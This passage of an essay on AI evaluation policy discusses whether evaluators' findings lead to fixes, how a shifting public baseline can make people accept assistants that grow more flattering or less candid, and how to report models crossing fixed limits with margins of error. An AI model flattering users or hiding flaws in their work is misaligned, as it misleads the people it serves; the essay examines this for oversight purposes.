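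Finding a fault doesn't ensure that anyone will correct it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that inside access may achieve little if the findings have little influence on companies' decisions. A company might correct a fault because its own staff object or because the law requires it. Otherwise, much depends on whether customers, journalists and voters care. NPR reports that OpenAI promised inside access after the attack on Hugging Face, when worries about catastrophic risk had drawn public attention. METR's report on Anthropic then prompted calls for new regulation.

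An attack by AI agents would alarm almost anyone, whatever they grew up with. But if evaluators reported that assistants had become 20% more flattering since 2026, people used to flattery might think the new level was fine. A shifted public baseline is therefore less dangerous where experts can act without persuading the public, as they might if a law set limits and let a regulator enforce them. It remains dangerous for pleasant faults that break no law, because then experts have to persuade people who don't mind the faults.

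### Reporting a crossed limit

How experts present a change may affect whether people care about it. The frozen lake experiments suggest that a yes/no record of freezing attracts more attention than a gradual trend. For AI, experts could set limits in advance and announce when a model crosses one. In the earlier example, the user never noticed an assistant's quality falling from 100 by 2 points a year. With limits at 90, 80 and 70, the same user would get a clear warning about every five years.

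Parents would also understand a concrete limit more easily than an average. "This is the first version that fails to mention the main flaw in most weak essays" would be clearer to them than being told that a score fell from 3.9 to 3.6 on a candour scale.

A published upper limit can also mislead. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had sped up its research by less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement may have been accurate, but "about two" would have told readers more. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from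 its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Chance can also push a result across a limit. If a model flatters in 9.5% of cases and the limit is 10%, a test with 400 prompts will wrongly put it over the limit about one time in three. Evaluators should therefore publish the measurement and its margin of error along with the verdict. They should also keep the limit fixed once testing begins, or it will become another shifting baseline.
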